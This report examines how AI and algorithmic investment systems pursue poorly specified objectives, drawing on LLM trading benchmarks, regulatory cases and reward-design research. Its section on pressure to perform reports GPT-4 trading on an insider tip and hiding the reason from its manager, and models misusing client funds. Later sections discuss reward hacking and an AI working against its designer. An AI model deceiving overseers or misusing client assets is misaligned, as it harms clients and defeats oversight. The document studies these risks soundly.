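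Most hard-rule failures involved a 15% limit on any single asset. GPT-5.4 broke it 31 times per 100 decisions and Qwen3-Max 36 times. The breaches generally came from mistakes in adding new orders to existing holdings and allowing for price changes, rather than from misunderstanding the rule. Qwen3-Max often treated 15% as a target, but a holding bought at exactly 15% of the account exceeds the limit as soon as that asset does better than the rest of the account.

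The client's preferences may have made this more likely. One preference is to keep at least 30% of holdings in a group of cryptocurrencies such as ether and solana, and another is to keep only 5% to 15% in cash. If the agent buys only ether and solana from that group, each has to average about 13% to 14% of the whole account, very close to the hard limit. Whoever writes the mandate can use an optimiser to find such conflicts before an agent starts trading.

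These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer arithmetic mistakes. But even the best agent broke a hard rule in about one in nine rounds, so a program needs to check each trade before execution, as with the reinforcement-learning agents that learned their limits.

### When the model knows what its measurements are for

A model that reads the mandate also learns what the client hopes to achieve, and this can distort its reading of other information. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (Cao, Jiang and Xu, 2026), GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of S&P 500 companies' earnings calls and rated each company's business sentiment from −1 to 1. One version of the prompt included an extra sentence disclosing that the score would help predict the company's share return that month.

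Cao and colleagues then measured the return from buying the 20% of companies with the highest scores and shorting the 20% with the lowest. The sample ran from January 2022 to December 2024, and the model's training data ended in October 2023.

| Average monthly return | Before the training cutoff | After the training cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose disclosed | 1.552% | 2.269% |
| Purpose withheld | 1.069% | 2.239% |
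| Difference | 0.483 points | 0.030 points |

Before the cutoff, the extra sentence seemed to add almost 6% a year. After the cutoff, the advantage disappeared, and forecasts based on scores produced with the sentence became slightly less accurate than the others. Telling the model that returns were the goal probably caused training data about later events to influence its scores. Tests with Gemini 2.5, which has a later cutoff, showed the same pattern.

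Cao and colleagues could read GPT-5's reasoning, which shows how this happens. They asked it to score First Republic Bank for April 2023, just before the bank failed on 1 May. When they disclosed the purpose, the model's reasoning mentioned the coming failure, and it gave −0.55. Without the purpose, it relied on the transcript and gave 0.3.

Leaving out the sentence may not be enough. Asking earlier in the conversation whether sentiment predicts returns had nearly the same effect. Telling the model to check its own reasoning for hindsight reduced the bias by only about 45%.

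The results after the cutoff are fairly reassuring for a live fund, because knowing the purpose made little difference to returns. The main danger is choosing a system because of a back-test that its training data have inflated. Cao and colleagues didn't test a full IPS, but their findings are relevant to the self-driving portfolio, in which every agent reads the IPS. The agents that choose a portfolio need to know the client's goals, but a designer can withhold the IPS, and any conversation that hints at it, from an agent that only rates a transcript.

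### Pressure to perform

Most of the errors the agents made in *LiveMACE* were miscalculations, but a model could also break a rule to get better results. In a 2023 simulation by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, GPT-4 managed a portfolio under pressure to perform, traded on an insider tip and often hid the reason for the trade from its manager.

*Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), by Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues at the Bank of Italy, tested whether language models would misuse client funds. Each model played the chief executive of a financial firm who could use customers' assets to repay the firm's debts. The models differed widely in how readily they did so. Changing the executive's attitude to risk, the expected profit or the regulation shifted their choices in the directions that economic theory predicts, but by different amounts. A firm that replaces one model with another should therefore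 repeat its conduct tests, even if the prompt stays the same.

The 2026 evidence from Zhao and colleagues is indirect. Their prompt told the rule-following agents that "Profit is your primary mission" and instructed them to seek gains aggressively within the hard rules. One of the client's preferences also penalised agents that made no trade for two rounds in a row. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max, which the paper describes as more profit-oriented, broke the concentration limit most often. But every rule-following agent received the same prompt, so the test can't show whether the emphasis on profit caused the breaches.

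A firm could test this by giving an agent the pension mandate twice, once with neutral instructions and once with a warning that the fund is behind its target and the trustees may dismiss the manager. Any difference in breaches would measure the effect of the pressure. The test should also include opportunities for misconduct that wouldn't breach the portfolio limits. A purchase based on inside information can comply with the tobacco ban and the 4% tracking-error limit, so the firm has to control what information the agent receives and keep a record of what it used.

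## What have court and regulatory cases shown?

The court and regulatory cases below involve real clients and losses, whereas the language-model agents in the last section mostly traded in simulated accounts. But almost all of these cases ended in settlements. A firm that settles with the SEC usually accepts an order without admitting or denying the findings in it, so no court has tested them.

### Schwab's cash allocations

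Charles Schwab launched a robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, in 2015 and advertised it as having no advisory or hidden fees. Schwab told clients in its disclosures that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash each portfolio held. According to the SEC's order of June 2022, Schwab had instead set the cash levels in advance so that its affiliated bank would earn a minimum revenue. The bank lent the cash out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk.

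Suppose a client has $100,000 in such a portfolio, with 10% in cash, and the bank earns two percentage points more on that cash than it pays the client. The bank makes $200 a year without the client seeing a charge, the same amount it would make from a 0.2% fee on the whole portfolio.

The self-driving portfolio described earlier held 8.1% in cash, which can be sensible, depending on the reason. A revenue goal like Schwab's could enter an optimiser as a minimum cash weight, while the objective function covered only the client's return and risk. Changing the revenue figures and rerunning the optimiser, the test suggested earlier for a biased robo-adviser, would then leave the portfolio unchanged, because people had already turned the revenue goal into a limit. The limit's shadow price, here the client's gain from holding slightly less cash, would be more informative. A high shadow price doesn't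 prove a conflict of interest, because some clients need cash for withdrawals, but the firm should be able to explain whose need the limit serves.

Three Schwab subsidiaries paid $187 million to settle with the SEC, including a $135 million penalty, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. According to *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC*, Schwab tells clients in its disclosures to understand the role of cash and how the company earns income from it. The disclosures let clients take this conflict of interest into account but do not remove it.

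### Tax-loss harvesting and wash sales

Some robo-advisers offer tax-loss harvesting, which means selling investments that have fallen in value so that clients can deduct the losses from their taxable gains or income. The software then buys something similar to keep the portfolio's exposure roughly the same.

Suppose a client's fund has fallen from $10,000 to $8,000. Selling it produces a $2,000 loss, which saves $400 at a 20% tax rate. If the replacement fund later recovers to $10,000 and the client sells, the $2,000 gain is taxed at $400, so the client has only delayed the tax. If the delay lasts ten years and money earns 5% a year, it is worth about $154 in today's money. The amount of losses harvested is therefore a loose proxy for the client's benefit, and a client with nothing to deduct the loss from may gain nothing that year.

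Wash sales further weaken the link between harvested losses and tax savings. US tax rules generally disallow a loss if the client buys the same or a "substantially identical" security within 30 days before or after the sale. Wealthfront's *What is a "wash sale" and why does it matter?* explains that the disallowed loss is added to the tax cost of the securities the client bought back, which usually postpones the benefit. Suppose the client deposits money two weeks after the sale, and the software buys $500 of the original fund at the same price. That replaces one-sixteenth of the shares sold, so $125 of the loss is disallowed, but a simple total of harvested losses would still be $2,000. An algorithm that maximised this total could increase it by selling a fund and buying it straight back every time it dipped, with almost no tax savings for the client.

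From October 2012 to May 2016, Wealthfront's white paper told clients that it monitored all the accounts it managed for them to avoid any trades that might trigger a wash sale. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), the software didn't do this, and wash sales could occur when it rebalanced a portfolio or a client requested a trade. They occurred in at least 31% of the accounts enrolled in the tax-loss harvesting service. But from 2014 to 2016, wash sales made up only about 2.3% of the losses harvested, perhaps because many of them were small, like the $500 purchase above.

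Wealthfront paid $250,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC objected to the false statement. It did not find that the software maximised harvested losses, so the case illustrates how that proxy can fail but does not prove that Wealthfront pursued it. Wealthfront could have kept its promise, which covered only accounts it managed. Preventing every wash sale is harder. Wealthfront's *To which accounts does the wash sale rule apply?* warns that the tax rule covers all of a client's investing accounts, including retirement accounts at other firms.

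### Three ways Betterment lost tax benefits

Betterment, another robo-adviser, told clients that it scanned their portfolios daily for losses to harvest. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) describes three problems that together cost clients about $4 million in potential tax benefits. The averages below come from dividing the SEC's figures.

| Problem | Clients or accounts affected | Tax benefits lost | Average |
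|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning every other day | About 25,000 | $1.9 million | $76 |
| No harvesting where portfolios overlapped | At least 3,200 | $1.0 million | About $310 |
| Two coding errors that switched the service off | At least 700 | $1.1 million | About $1,570 |

Betterment halved its scanning frequency in January 2016 because of constraints on its overall trading volume. It didn't analyse what this would cost clients, and until 2019 some of its marketing still promised daily scans.

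The second problem came from an attempt to protect clients. Some clients combined a Betterment portfolio with one from another manager, and both could hold the same funds. Selling a fund in one portfolio and buying it in the other could create a wash sale, so Betterment blocked harvesting where certain overlaps created that risk. This was closer to the client's real aim than harvesting every available loss, but Betterment didn't disclose that combining portfolios could reduce the benefit of harvesting.

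The two coding errors affected the fewest accounts but had the highest cost per account. One lasted nearly three years. Betterment learned of both only after outsiders asked about them, although routinely comparing the accounts enrolled with the accounts scanned should have caught them much earlier.

Betterment paid $9 million into a fund for affected clients, again without admitting or denying the findings. According to PLANADVISER, Betterment said the problems involved less than 1% of the losses it had harvested since 2014 and that it expected the median payment to be under $100.

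### A scaling error at AXA Rosenberg

AXA Rosenberg managed money with a three-part model. The first part predicted which shares would do well, the second estimated their risks, and the third, an optimiser, balanced the two against a benchmark chosen by the client. The objective was sound, and the firm told clients that the model controlled risks common to many shares, such as industry or country risks.

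According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), the firm introduced a new risk model in April 2007. Some of the model's components sent figures to the optimiser as decimals and others as percentages. Two programmers made an error in the code that should have converted the decimals, so the optimiser gave far too little weight to common risks.

In the earlier example of a hidden risk factor, specific risks and the factor would each have produced a tracking error of 3% alone, and together produced 4.2%. If the optimiser uses 3 for the specific risk and 0.03 for the factor's risk, it calculates a variance of 9.0009 instead of 18. The calculated tracking error is then 3.0%, and bets on the factor appear to add almost no risk. AXA Rosenberg's clients complained of too much exposure to certain industries, as one would expect from such an error.

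Nobody independently checked the programmers' work, and simulations before the launch did not reveal the problem. A more targeted test would have been to double the estimated risk of one industry and see whether the optimiser reduced its holdings in that industry.

An employee found the error in June 2009 while testing the next version. The SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011) found that Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, told staff to keep quiet about it and not to fix it yet. In October he told the board that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes in the model. Staff corrected the error in the US portfolios in September and in the others by early November, but the firm did not tell clients until April 2010 and in the meantime blamed market volatility for poor results.

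The error harmed 608 of 1,421 client portfolios and caused $216.8 million in losses. The SEC (2011) announced that the firm had agreed to pay $217 million to clients and a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry. Neither admitted nor denied the findings. Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011) reports a further settlement with investors who had sued.

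### Copied forecasts at Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a US investment firm, combines forecasts from many models, so a new model is useful if it adds information the others lack. The SEC alleges in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) that a former Two Sigma employee, Jian Wu, secretly changed at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023 so that they effectively copied other models' forecasts. Wu allegedly presented the forecasts as unique and received millions of dollars in incentive pay as a result.

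A copied forecast can look excellent by itself. If a fund gives equal weight to ten independent models, each with an information ratio of 0.3, their combined ratio is 0.3 × √10, or about 0.95. If one model becomes a copy of another, the fund is using only nine models, with double weight on one of them.

| Models used | Combined information ratio | Largest single forecast's share of variance |
|---|---|---|
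| Ten independent models | 0.95 | 10% |
| Nine independent models and a copy | 0.87 | 33% |
| Nine independent models, copy removed | 0.90 | 11% |

The copy still has a ratio of 0.3 when measured alone, so a bonus based on that ratio would reward its author as much as the original's author, even though removing the copy would improve the fund. Paying for each model's contribution to the fund would remove this incentive, provided the firm calculated the contribution using code the model's author couldn't change.

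Two Sigma staff had warned that many employees had unrestricted access to a database of model parameters, but the firm took four years to deal with the weakness, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). In January 2025, the firm agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. It also voluntarily repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost money. Other client funds did better than they otherwise would have, but their gains didn't compensate the clients who lost money. Checking only the firm's total profit could therefore have hidden the harm.

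The separate case against Wu rests on allegations. Prosecutors also brought criminal charges and in September 2025 described him as a fugitive, according to Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC-Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025).

### Unilever and the meaning of a 3% tolerance

Unilever's dispute with Mercury Asset Management was about what the numbers in a mandate meant, though no algorithm was at fault. Unilever's British pension fund had originally told its managers to maximise long-term returns with an acceptable level of risk. According to IPE, the new mandate set a target of 1% above the benchmark over three years and a "downside risk tolerance" of −3% over any four consecutive quarters.

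Mercury returned 9.9% in 1997 while the benchmark rose 17.8%, according to PLANSPONSOR's *In Depth*, and it fell further behind in the first quarter of 1998. Unilever dismissed Mercury and sued for £130 million. The claim covered only 15 months, too short to judge a three-year target, so the tolerance mattered more. Mondaq's *The Unilever/MAM case* recounts the trustee's allegation that Mercury had negligently failed to contain the risk of breaching that tolerance.

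Mercury's lawyers replied that the firm had no binding targets, and the judge suggested that a target under the agreement was "a pretty nebulous" concept, PLANSPONSOR reported during the trial. Merrill Lynch, which owned Mercury by then, blamed unpredictable markets and counterclaimed for £580,000 in unpaid fees.

The tolerance could have been a guarantee, a limit on risk or a point at which the two sides should talk. A guarantee would have forced Mercury to hold a portfolio very close to the benchmark, with little chance of beating it by 1%. A limit on risk needed a probability, which the reported wording lacks. The table assumes normally distributed active returns that average 1% a year.

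| Acceptable chance of trailing by more than 3% in a year | Highest tracking error | Information ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 4.0% | 0.25 |
| 1 in 20 | 2.4% | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.7% | 0.58 |

Mercury trailed its benchmark by 7.9 percentage points in 1997. If returns followed a bell curve, a result at least that bad would occur about once in 77 years with a tracking error of 4%, and about once in 8,000 years with 2.4%. Real returns have more extreme years than that, but the result still suggests that the portfolio took more risk than a strict reading of the tolerance allowed. The portfolio's composition also suggests this. Unilever's investment chief told the court that Mercury's approach included owning only one of Britain's ten largest shares and no banks, insurers or pharmaceutical companies (Griffiths, 2001, *Unilever executive denies she knew of risks taken with assets*).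 She denied having known about this approach.

The case settled during the trial in December 2001 for an estimated £70 million, without an admission of guilt, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Unilever Settlement Unsettling to Many*. The court therefore never decided what the tolerance required, which would have to be specified before an optimiser could start trading.

### Tyndaris and the promises about K1

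VWM, the company of a Hong Kong investor, hired Tyndaris to trade its money with K1, an AI system meant to predict market moves from news and social media. Press reports in 2019 described losses of more than $20 million in a single day in February 2018. Tyndaris sued in London for about $3 million in fees, and VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do and how well it had been tested.

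The counterclaim concerned what people had promised about the system, so a court could have decided much of it without working out why K1 made each trade. No trial judgment appears to have followed, so VWM's allegations remain unproven.

### Sorting the cases by cause

Most of these cases have more than one cause, so the table lists the first fault separately from what made it worse or led to a legal dispute.

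| Case | First fault | What else went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Schwab | Wrong objective: bank revenue helped set the cash level | Misleading disclosure |
| Two Sigma | Wrong measurement: copied forecasts allegedly counted as new ones | Weak control of model parameters |
| AXA Rosenberg | Wrong code: common risks lost their weight | Concealment |
| Wealthfront | Wrong disclosure: it promised monitoring that didn't exist | Possibly wrong measurement, if it counted disallowed losses |
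| Betterment | Wrong disclosure for scanning and overlaps, wrong code for the rest | Poor communication between engineers and compliance staff |
| Unilever | Ambiguous objective, never resolved in court | Disagreement about what the trustees knew |
| Tyndaris | Wrong disclosure, as alleged by VWM | Unknown |

WisdomTree's faulty exclusions, described earlier, involved both incomplete data and inaccurate disclosure. So did the case of Hedgeable, a small robo-adviser. It advertised its clients' performance using less than 4% of their accounts, and those accounts had above-average returns. The SEC (2018) announced that Hedgeable paid $80,000.

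Disclosure appears so often in these cases partly because a regulator can prove a false statement by comparing a brochure with the code, whereas a poorly chosen objective may break no rule if the firm described it accurately. The fraud charges against AXA Rosenberg, for example, rested on what the firm told clients and what it hid from them. If it had fixed the error and repaid clients at once, there might have been no public case.

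Court and regulatory cases don't show how common each kind of fault is, because some faults may be more likely than others to lead to a case. Suppose 100 firms have a wrong objective and another 100 have made a false statement, and regulators bring cases against 1% of the first group and 20% of the second. The public record would contain one wrong objective and 20 false statements, although the two faults are equally common. Nobody knows the real detection rates, or how many firms run similar systems without trouble. In its account of the *AXA Rosenberg* investigation, the SEC calls the resulting actions the first ever to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model. Investment firms had used such models for decades by then, so earlier errors almost certainly went unreported or never led to a case.

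Proxy failures, in which a manager meets the stated target but not the client's actual goal, are especially likely to be missing from court and regulatory cases. If a pension manager beats the target index while the fund's assets fall well below its liabilities, the manager has met the target and made no false statement, so the trustees would have little to take to a regulator or a court.

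## Do framing exercises and domain knowledge reduce these errors?

Proxy failures rarely reach a court or a regulator, so the evidence on preventing them comes from other fields. Psychologists and decision analysts have tested how well people list their own objectives, and AI researchers have studied how developers write rewards. The studies below give good reason to hold a framing exercise, but none compared asset managers who held one with managers who didn't, so they don't show that it leads to better portfolios.

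### What people leave out

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in a decision they knew well. The students then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the relevant ones and marked which of these they had already listed.

| Decision | Usable participants | Relevant objectives they had listed | Relevant objectives they had missed | Missed at least one of their top five |
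|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of business school, full-time students | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 71% |
| Choice of business school, executive students | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 79% |
| Choice of summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 | Not measured |

All three groups missed more than half of their relevant objectives, including important ones. Among the full-time students, 10% had left out the objective they ranked first. The share was 35% among the executive students, perhaps because they ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had come up with themselves. The students choosing internships had a week to think and a reminder halfway through. They rated the objectives they had missed 6.8 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed.

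A master list can also suggest objectives that people didn't already have, and ticking a box takes little effort. The high ratings count against this explanation, although the students gave them after seeing the list. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the omissions lead to worse decisions.

They also describe a real case from the 1990s, in which Keeney interviewed 12 executives of Seagate Software for about an hour each. The combined list had 39 objectives, but the average executive had named only 14. Based on the published counts, four executives chosen at random would together have named about 80% of the list. A pension fund could therefore gain a lot by asking a handful of people separately before they meet, though it would still miss any objective that all of them overlook.

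Simple prompts help too. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) found in three experiments that people listed more objectives when they saw category names, or when someone challenged them to do better and warned that important objectives were missing. The quality of the lists didn't fall. Sample objectives, or a challenge without the warning, helped less.

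In Morningstar's *Mining for Goals*, Murphy, Lamas and Sin asked Americans who had not yet retired to rank their top three investment goals, then to rank a master list that combined those three with 17 common goals. About 26% replaced their top goal, and 73% replaced at least one of their top three. Some moved from a vague goal, such as "grow wealth", to a more specific one, such as feeling secure about their finances now.

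In the journal version, Sin, Murphy and Lamas (2019) analysed responses from 307 people after removing 102 that were incomplete, slow or unserious. No control group ranked goals twice without seeing the list, so some of the changes may be ordinary wavering. The participants also weren't investing real money. In a separate comparison, 362 people ranked the 17 goals directly, while 367 repeatedly picked the most and least important goals in sets of four. The two methods' average rankings had a correlation of 0.89, so an adviser can probably use direct ranking, which is simpler.

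A team can also look for omissions by running a premortem, in which it imagines that its project has already failed and writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method. Its supporters often cite a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, in which people gave fuller explanations of an event when they treated it as certain. That makes a premortem a sensible way to collect possible failures, but the experiment didn't test whether projects then go better.

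### Experts who misstate the problem

RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024) draws on interviews with data scientists and engineers. TechSpot reports that there were 65, each with at least five years' experience. The most common cause of failure they described was that people in the business misunderstood or miscommunicated the problem they wanted AI to solve. RAND recommends making sure that technical staff understand a project's purpose and context. However, the interviewees were technical staff, who may notice their managers' mistakes more readily than their own. The widely repeated figure that 80% of AI projects fail is an outside estimate that RAND cites, not a result of these interviews.

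Technical experts also write bad objectives. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 reinforcement-learning experts a simple task on a small grid. The agent had to spend as much time as possible not hungry. It could eat only in one corner and drink only in another, and it could not eat while thirsty. The experts wrote the reward and chose a learning algorithm and its settings.

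In this toy world, 53% of the experts wrote a reward whose best strategy differed from the intended task. 68% overfitted the reward to their own algorithm or settings, meaning another reward would have worked better across a wider range of algorithms and settings. Many experts scored each situation by how good it looked, whereas the agent maximises the total reward over time.

The same mistake is easy to make with the pension mandate. Suppose a designer gives the agent 1 point for each month it beats the index and, to reward caution, 0.7 points for each month it holds the index. A manager with an information ratio of 0.5 beats the index in only about 56% of months, which earns about 20 points over three years, while holding the index throughout earns about 25. The agent therefore learns to hold the index, even though the designer seems right to reward beating it more than matching it, and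 the client pays active fees for an index fund.

Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same for all eight self-driving publications whose authors described their process. Trial and error on historical market data adds to the backtest overfitting described earlier. That paper's journal version, by Knox, Allievi and Banzhaf (2023), offers eight sanity checks that a designer can apply to a reward before choosing an algorithm.

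Trustees can help with such checks. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) found that people without AI expertise could specify and interpret rewards about as well as goals in simple tasks, although they strongly preferred goals.

### A framing exercise for the pension mandate

The seven-step exercise below combines these findings with the problems from earlier sections. It needs the trustees, the actuary who estimates the liabilities, someone who pays the pensions, the portfolio manager and the programmer.

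1. Write the promise in the client's words.
2. List outcomes the client would reject.
3. Draft the objective.
4. Look for the portfolio that scores best while serving the client worst.
5. Price the trade-offs.
6. Divide the limits into hard and soft.
7. Name an owner and the events that trigger a revision.

The trustees might write: "Pay every pension in full and on time, without emergency money from the employer, and own no tobacco companies." This leaves out the 1.5% target, which is only a means of keeping the promise. The actuary can add what the promise depends on, such as interest rates. If the pensions fall due in 15 years on average, a one-point fall in rates raises the liabilities by roughly 15%.

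Each participant first lists unacceptable outcomes alone. The chair then suggests categories, such as money, timing, reputation and fairness between members, and warns that something important is still missing. The list might include assets falling below 60% of liabilities, a forced sale of shares to pay pensions, paying active management fees for an index fund, and a newspaper report about tobacco holdings. The person who pays the pensions may know that many members can take a lump sum in the same quarter, which past returns would not show.

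The first draft of the objective is the earlier one, with both the risk penalty and the 4% cap. Knowledge of taxes and data matters here because it changes what the numbers mean. Some indexes deduct tax from foreign dividends. If dividends are 2% a year, the index deducts 15% of that and the pension fund is exempt, the fund will beat its benchmark by 0.3% a year, a fifth of the trustees' target, without any skill. A database may also list a company's December results under 31 December, although the company published them in March. A model trained on those dates would seem to predict returns because it used information that nobody had at the time.

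In the fourth step, the team picks a harm from its list and uses the optimiser to find the permitted portfolio that does the most of that harm while scoring almost as well as the best one. Strategies A and B from the first section, which score the same on this objective, are an example of the difference this search can uncover. Suppose the index falls by 20%, liabilities rise from €100 million to €110 million, and each strategy has its bad year at the same time. The fund would keep €77.5 million with A, or 70% of its liabilities, and €61.9 million with B, or 56%.

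Rani and colleagues would call this objective underspecified, because behaviour the designer did not intend is also optimal. The team can respond by banning sold options and limiting the loss in a simulated crash, then run the search again with another harm. The search covers only harms that somebody has named and instruments that the program can simulate, so it relies on people who know where losses can go unnoticed.

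To price the trade-off between return and risk, the chair can ask the trustees a question about a bet. Compared with holding the index, how large a gain would they need to accept an even chance of that gain or a 2% loss? If they name a gain g for a loss l, the bet has an average of (g − l) ÷ 2 and a variance of [(g + l) ÷ 2]². The penalty that makes it exactly as good as the index is

λ = 2(g − l) ÷ (g + l)²

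A λ of 8.3, the value used so far, corresponds to a gain of 3.1%. If the trustees say 4% instead, λ is 11.1, and with an information ratio of 0.5 the optimiser will choose a tracking error of 2.25% and an expected active return of about 1.1%. The trustees cannot be this cautious and still expect 1.5% from this manager, and they should find that out before trading starts. A second question can test whether their answers are consistent. With λ at 11.1, they should want a gain of 1.3% to balance a 1% loss. If they say 2%, no single penalty describes their preferences.

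The team can then sort the limits.

| Rule | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No tobacco companies, and none whose involvement is unknown | Hard | The trustees promised it and a program can check it |
| Forecast tracking error of at most 4% after the algorithm's own trades | Hard | The algorithm can always avoid this breach |
| The same 4% limit when the market causes the breach | Soft, if the trustees agree to it in the mandate | A forced sale may cost more than the breach |
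| No sold options | Hard | It stops the simplest version of strategy B |
| At most 8 points behind the index in a simulated crash | Soft | The simulation may be wrong |
| 10% of the fund available in cash within a week | Soft | Estimates of trading volume are rough |
| Active return of 1.5% over three years | Soft | A manager who expects exactly 1.5% misses it half the time |

Finally, one named person is responsible for the objective and approves every change to it. Triggers for a review might include assets falling below 90% of liabilities, a change in tax or pension rules, a new data supplier, or a limit whose shadow price stays high for several months. Poor performance is a weak trigger by itself. For example, if the fund reviews the objective when the active return averages worse than −2% a year over three years, a manager with no skill and a tracking error of 3% would trigger a review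 only about one time in eight.

### Where domain knowledge misleads

Experience comes from particular markets, and people who have it can understand one risk well and miss another. British pension funds knew that falling interest rates raise liabilities, and many used borrowed money to protect themselves. When rates jumped in September 2022, these funds had to provide cash for those positions so quickly that some had to sell government bonds into a falling market. Besides actuaries who understood liabilities, the funds needed someone to ask how fast they could raise cash.

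Experts can also mistake a habit for an objective. A chief investment officer who caps emerging markets at 5% may be correcting for an unreliable risk estimate, as in Jagannathan and Ma's work on constraints, or may be reacting to one bad year. Writing down the reason for each limit helps later reviewers tell which it was. If the reason was poor data and the data have improved, they can remove the limit.

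Experts' interests matter too. Schwab's staff knew how cash allocations earned money for the company's bank, but that knowledge did not help clients. An adviser who earns more from complicated mandates can help trustees identify possible risks but shouldn't decide which trade-offs they accept.

### Checking the objective against what it produces

Once the algorithm has chosen a portfolio, the team can work backwards from it. This is inverse optimisation, which asks what somebody would have to believe or want for a given portfolio to be the best one. For the mean-variance objective, the active returns that justify the weights x are

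a = 2λΣx

apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choice, and provided that no other limit binds. Suppose the pension fund is overweight in a bank whose active return has a volatility of 20% and a correlation of 0.6 with the fund's active return. With tracking error of 3% and λ at 8.3, the position makes sense only if the bank should beat the index by about 6% a year. If the manager expects 2%, the position is too large or something outside the stated objective is holding it up.

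The calculation can also start from the forecast returns and infer the penalty. A manager who claims an information ratio of 0.5 but runs tracking error of only 1% is behaving as if the penalty λ were 25, three times the agreed value. But doubling both the forecasts and the penalty leaves the portfolio unchanged, so someone has to assume a value for one to infer the other. Inverse optimisation also cannot uncover a concern, such as liabilities, that never influenced the portfolio.

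In a related approach, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written objective as evidence of what its designer wants. It assumes that the designer chose the reward with certain situations in mind, so the reward is weaker evidence of what the designer wants elsewhere. The agent considers the goals that could explain the reward and acts cautiously when they conflict. The paper doesn't test this on portfolios, but a fund could apply the principle by recording which markets the trustees discussed. If interest rates then fell below anything in that record, the algorithm would stop adding risk and request guidance.

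The team should also keep some measures out of training, such as the fund's coverage of its liabilities in a simulated fall in interest rates, or the time needed to sell its holdings. If a held-out measure gets worse while the objective improves, the proxy may be failing, or the sacrifice may be worthwhile. In the earlier example with four scores, ease of selling falls from 7 to 5 while the client's total rises from 16 to 20. Stopping at the first decline would have lost that gain, so the team needs to set the lowest acceptable level for each measure in advance.

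Like a back-test, such a measure loses its value if the team keeps trying new versions until one passes. If each bad version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 unrelated bad versions will pass.

### Correcting a reward with human comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two results they prefer than to write a formula. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) therefore tests a reward function by measuring how well its rankings agree with a person's. The trustees could rank ten simulated three-year histories and compare their ranking with the objective's. The paper warns that the measure can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person really believes.

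Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, go further and use comparisons to change the reward:

new reward = written reward + correction

The method first trains an agent on the written reward. A person then compares the agent's behaviour with that of a safe reference strategy, which for the pension fund could be the index without tobacco. A neural network learns a correction that makes the reward agree with the person's judgements, and the process repeats. Training discourages corrections where the written reward already ranked a pair correctly. Where it ranked a pair wrongly, training favours lowering the reward for the worse behaviour over raising it for the better one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this because many bad rewards overvalue some action that the designer didn't foresee.

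On a set of tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, a computer simulated the comparisons from the true reward, with random errors. Real trustees may all make the same error, such as asking for less risk just after a crash.

Trustees may also judge a strategy by a lucky record. Those who saw one of strategy B's many three-year records without a bad year might well prefer it. The designer therefore has to choose which histories to show. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), simulated designers of a self-driving car's reward did better when a program searched for situations in which the reward might fail than when they were given random or difficult-looking situations. One revealing case was a nearly empty road with two other cars. For the pension fund, a quiet market in which the algorithm slowly builds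 up one large position may be just as useful as another replay of 2008.

### Limiting an agent whose goal is uncertain

These checks are meant to improve the objective, but a trained agent may still pursue something else. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study how much discretion a designer should give an AI that may not share the designer's goal. In their model, the designer can restrict the information the AI sees and fix how many cases it acts on, while the AI chooses which ones. The designer weighs the best possible result against the worst, in which the AI works against the designer.

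Their examples concern medical treatment, but the model also fits a simple trading problem. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 trades, each of which gains or loses one point. Without the agent, the manager would make none of them, because most lose.

| Winning trades | Least promising any trade can look to the agent | Trades it must make | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Certain to lose | 400 | +400 | −400 |
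| 400 | 30% chance of winning | 143 | +143 | −57 |
| 100 | Certain to lose | 100 | +100 | −100 |
| 100 | 5% chance of winning | 53 | +53 | −47 |

With full information, a hostile agent can do as much harm as a loyal one can do good. In the second row, the agent's information is restricted. It may still learn that a trade is certain to win, but never that its chance of winning is below 30%, so a hostile agent cannot pick out the sure losers. This restriction lowers the best-case result by 257 points and improves the worst case by 343.

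The restriction helps much less when only 100 trades win, because even an average trade is then likely to lose. Fudenberg and Liang show that a cautious designer should therefore delegate first where the odds are close to even, and expand to more predictable cases only by accepting more risk. A pension fund might let an agent choose between similar companies but not decide whether to keep its protection against falling interest rates.

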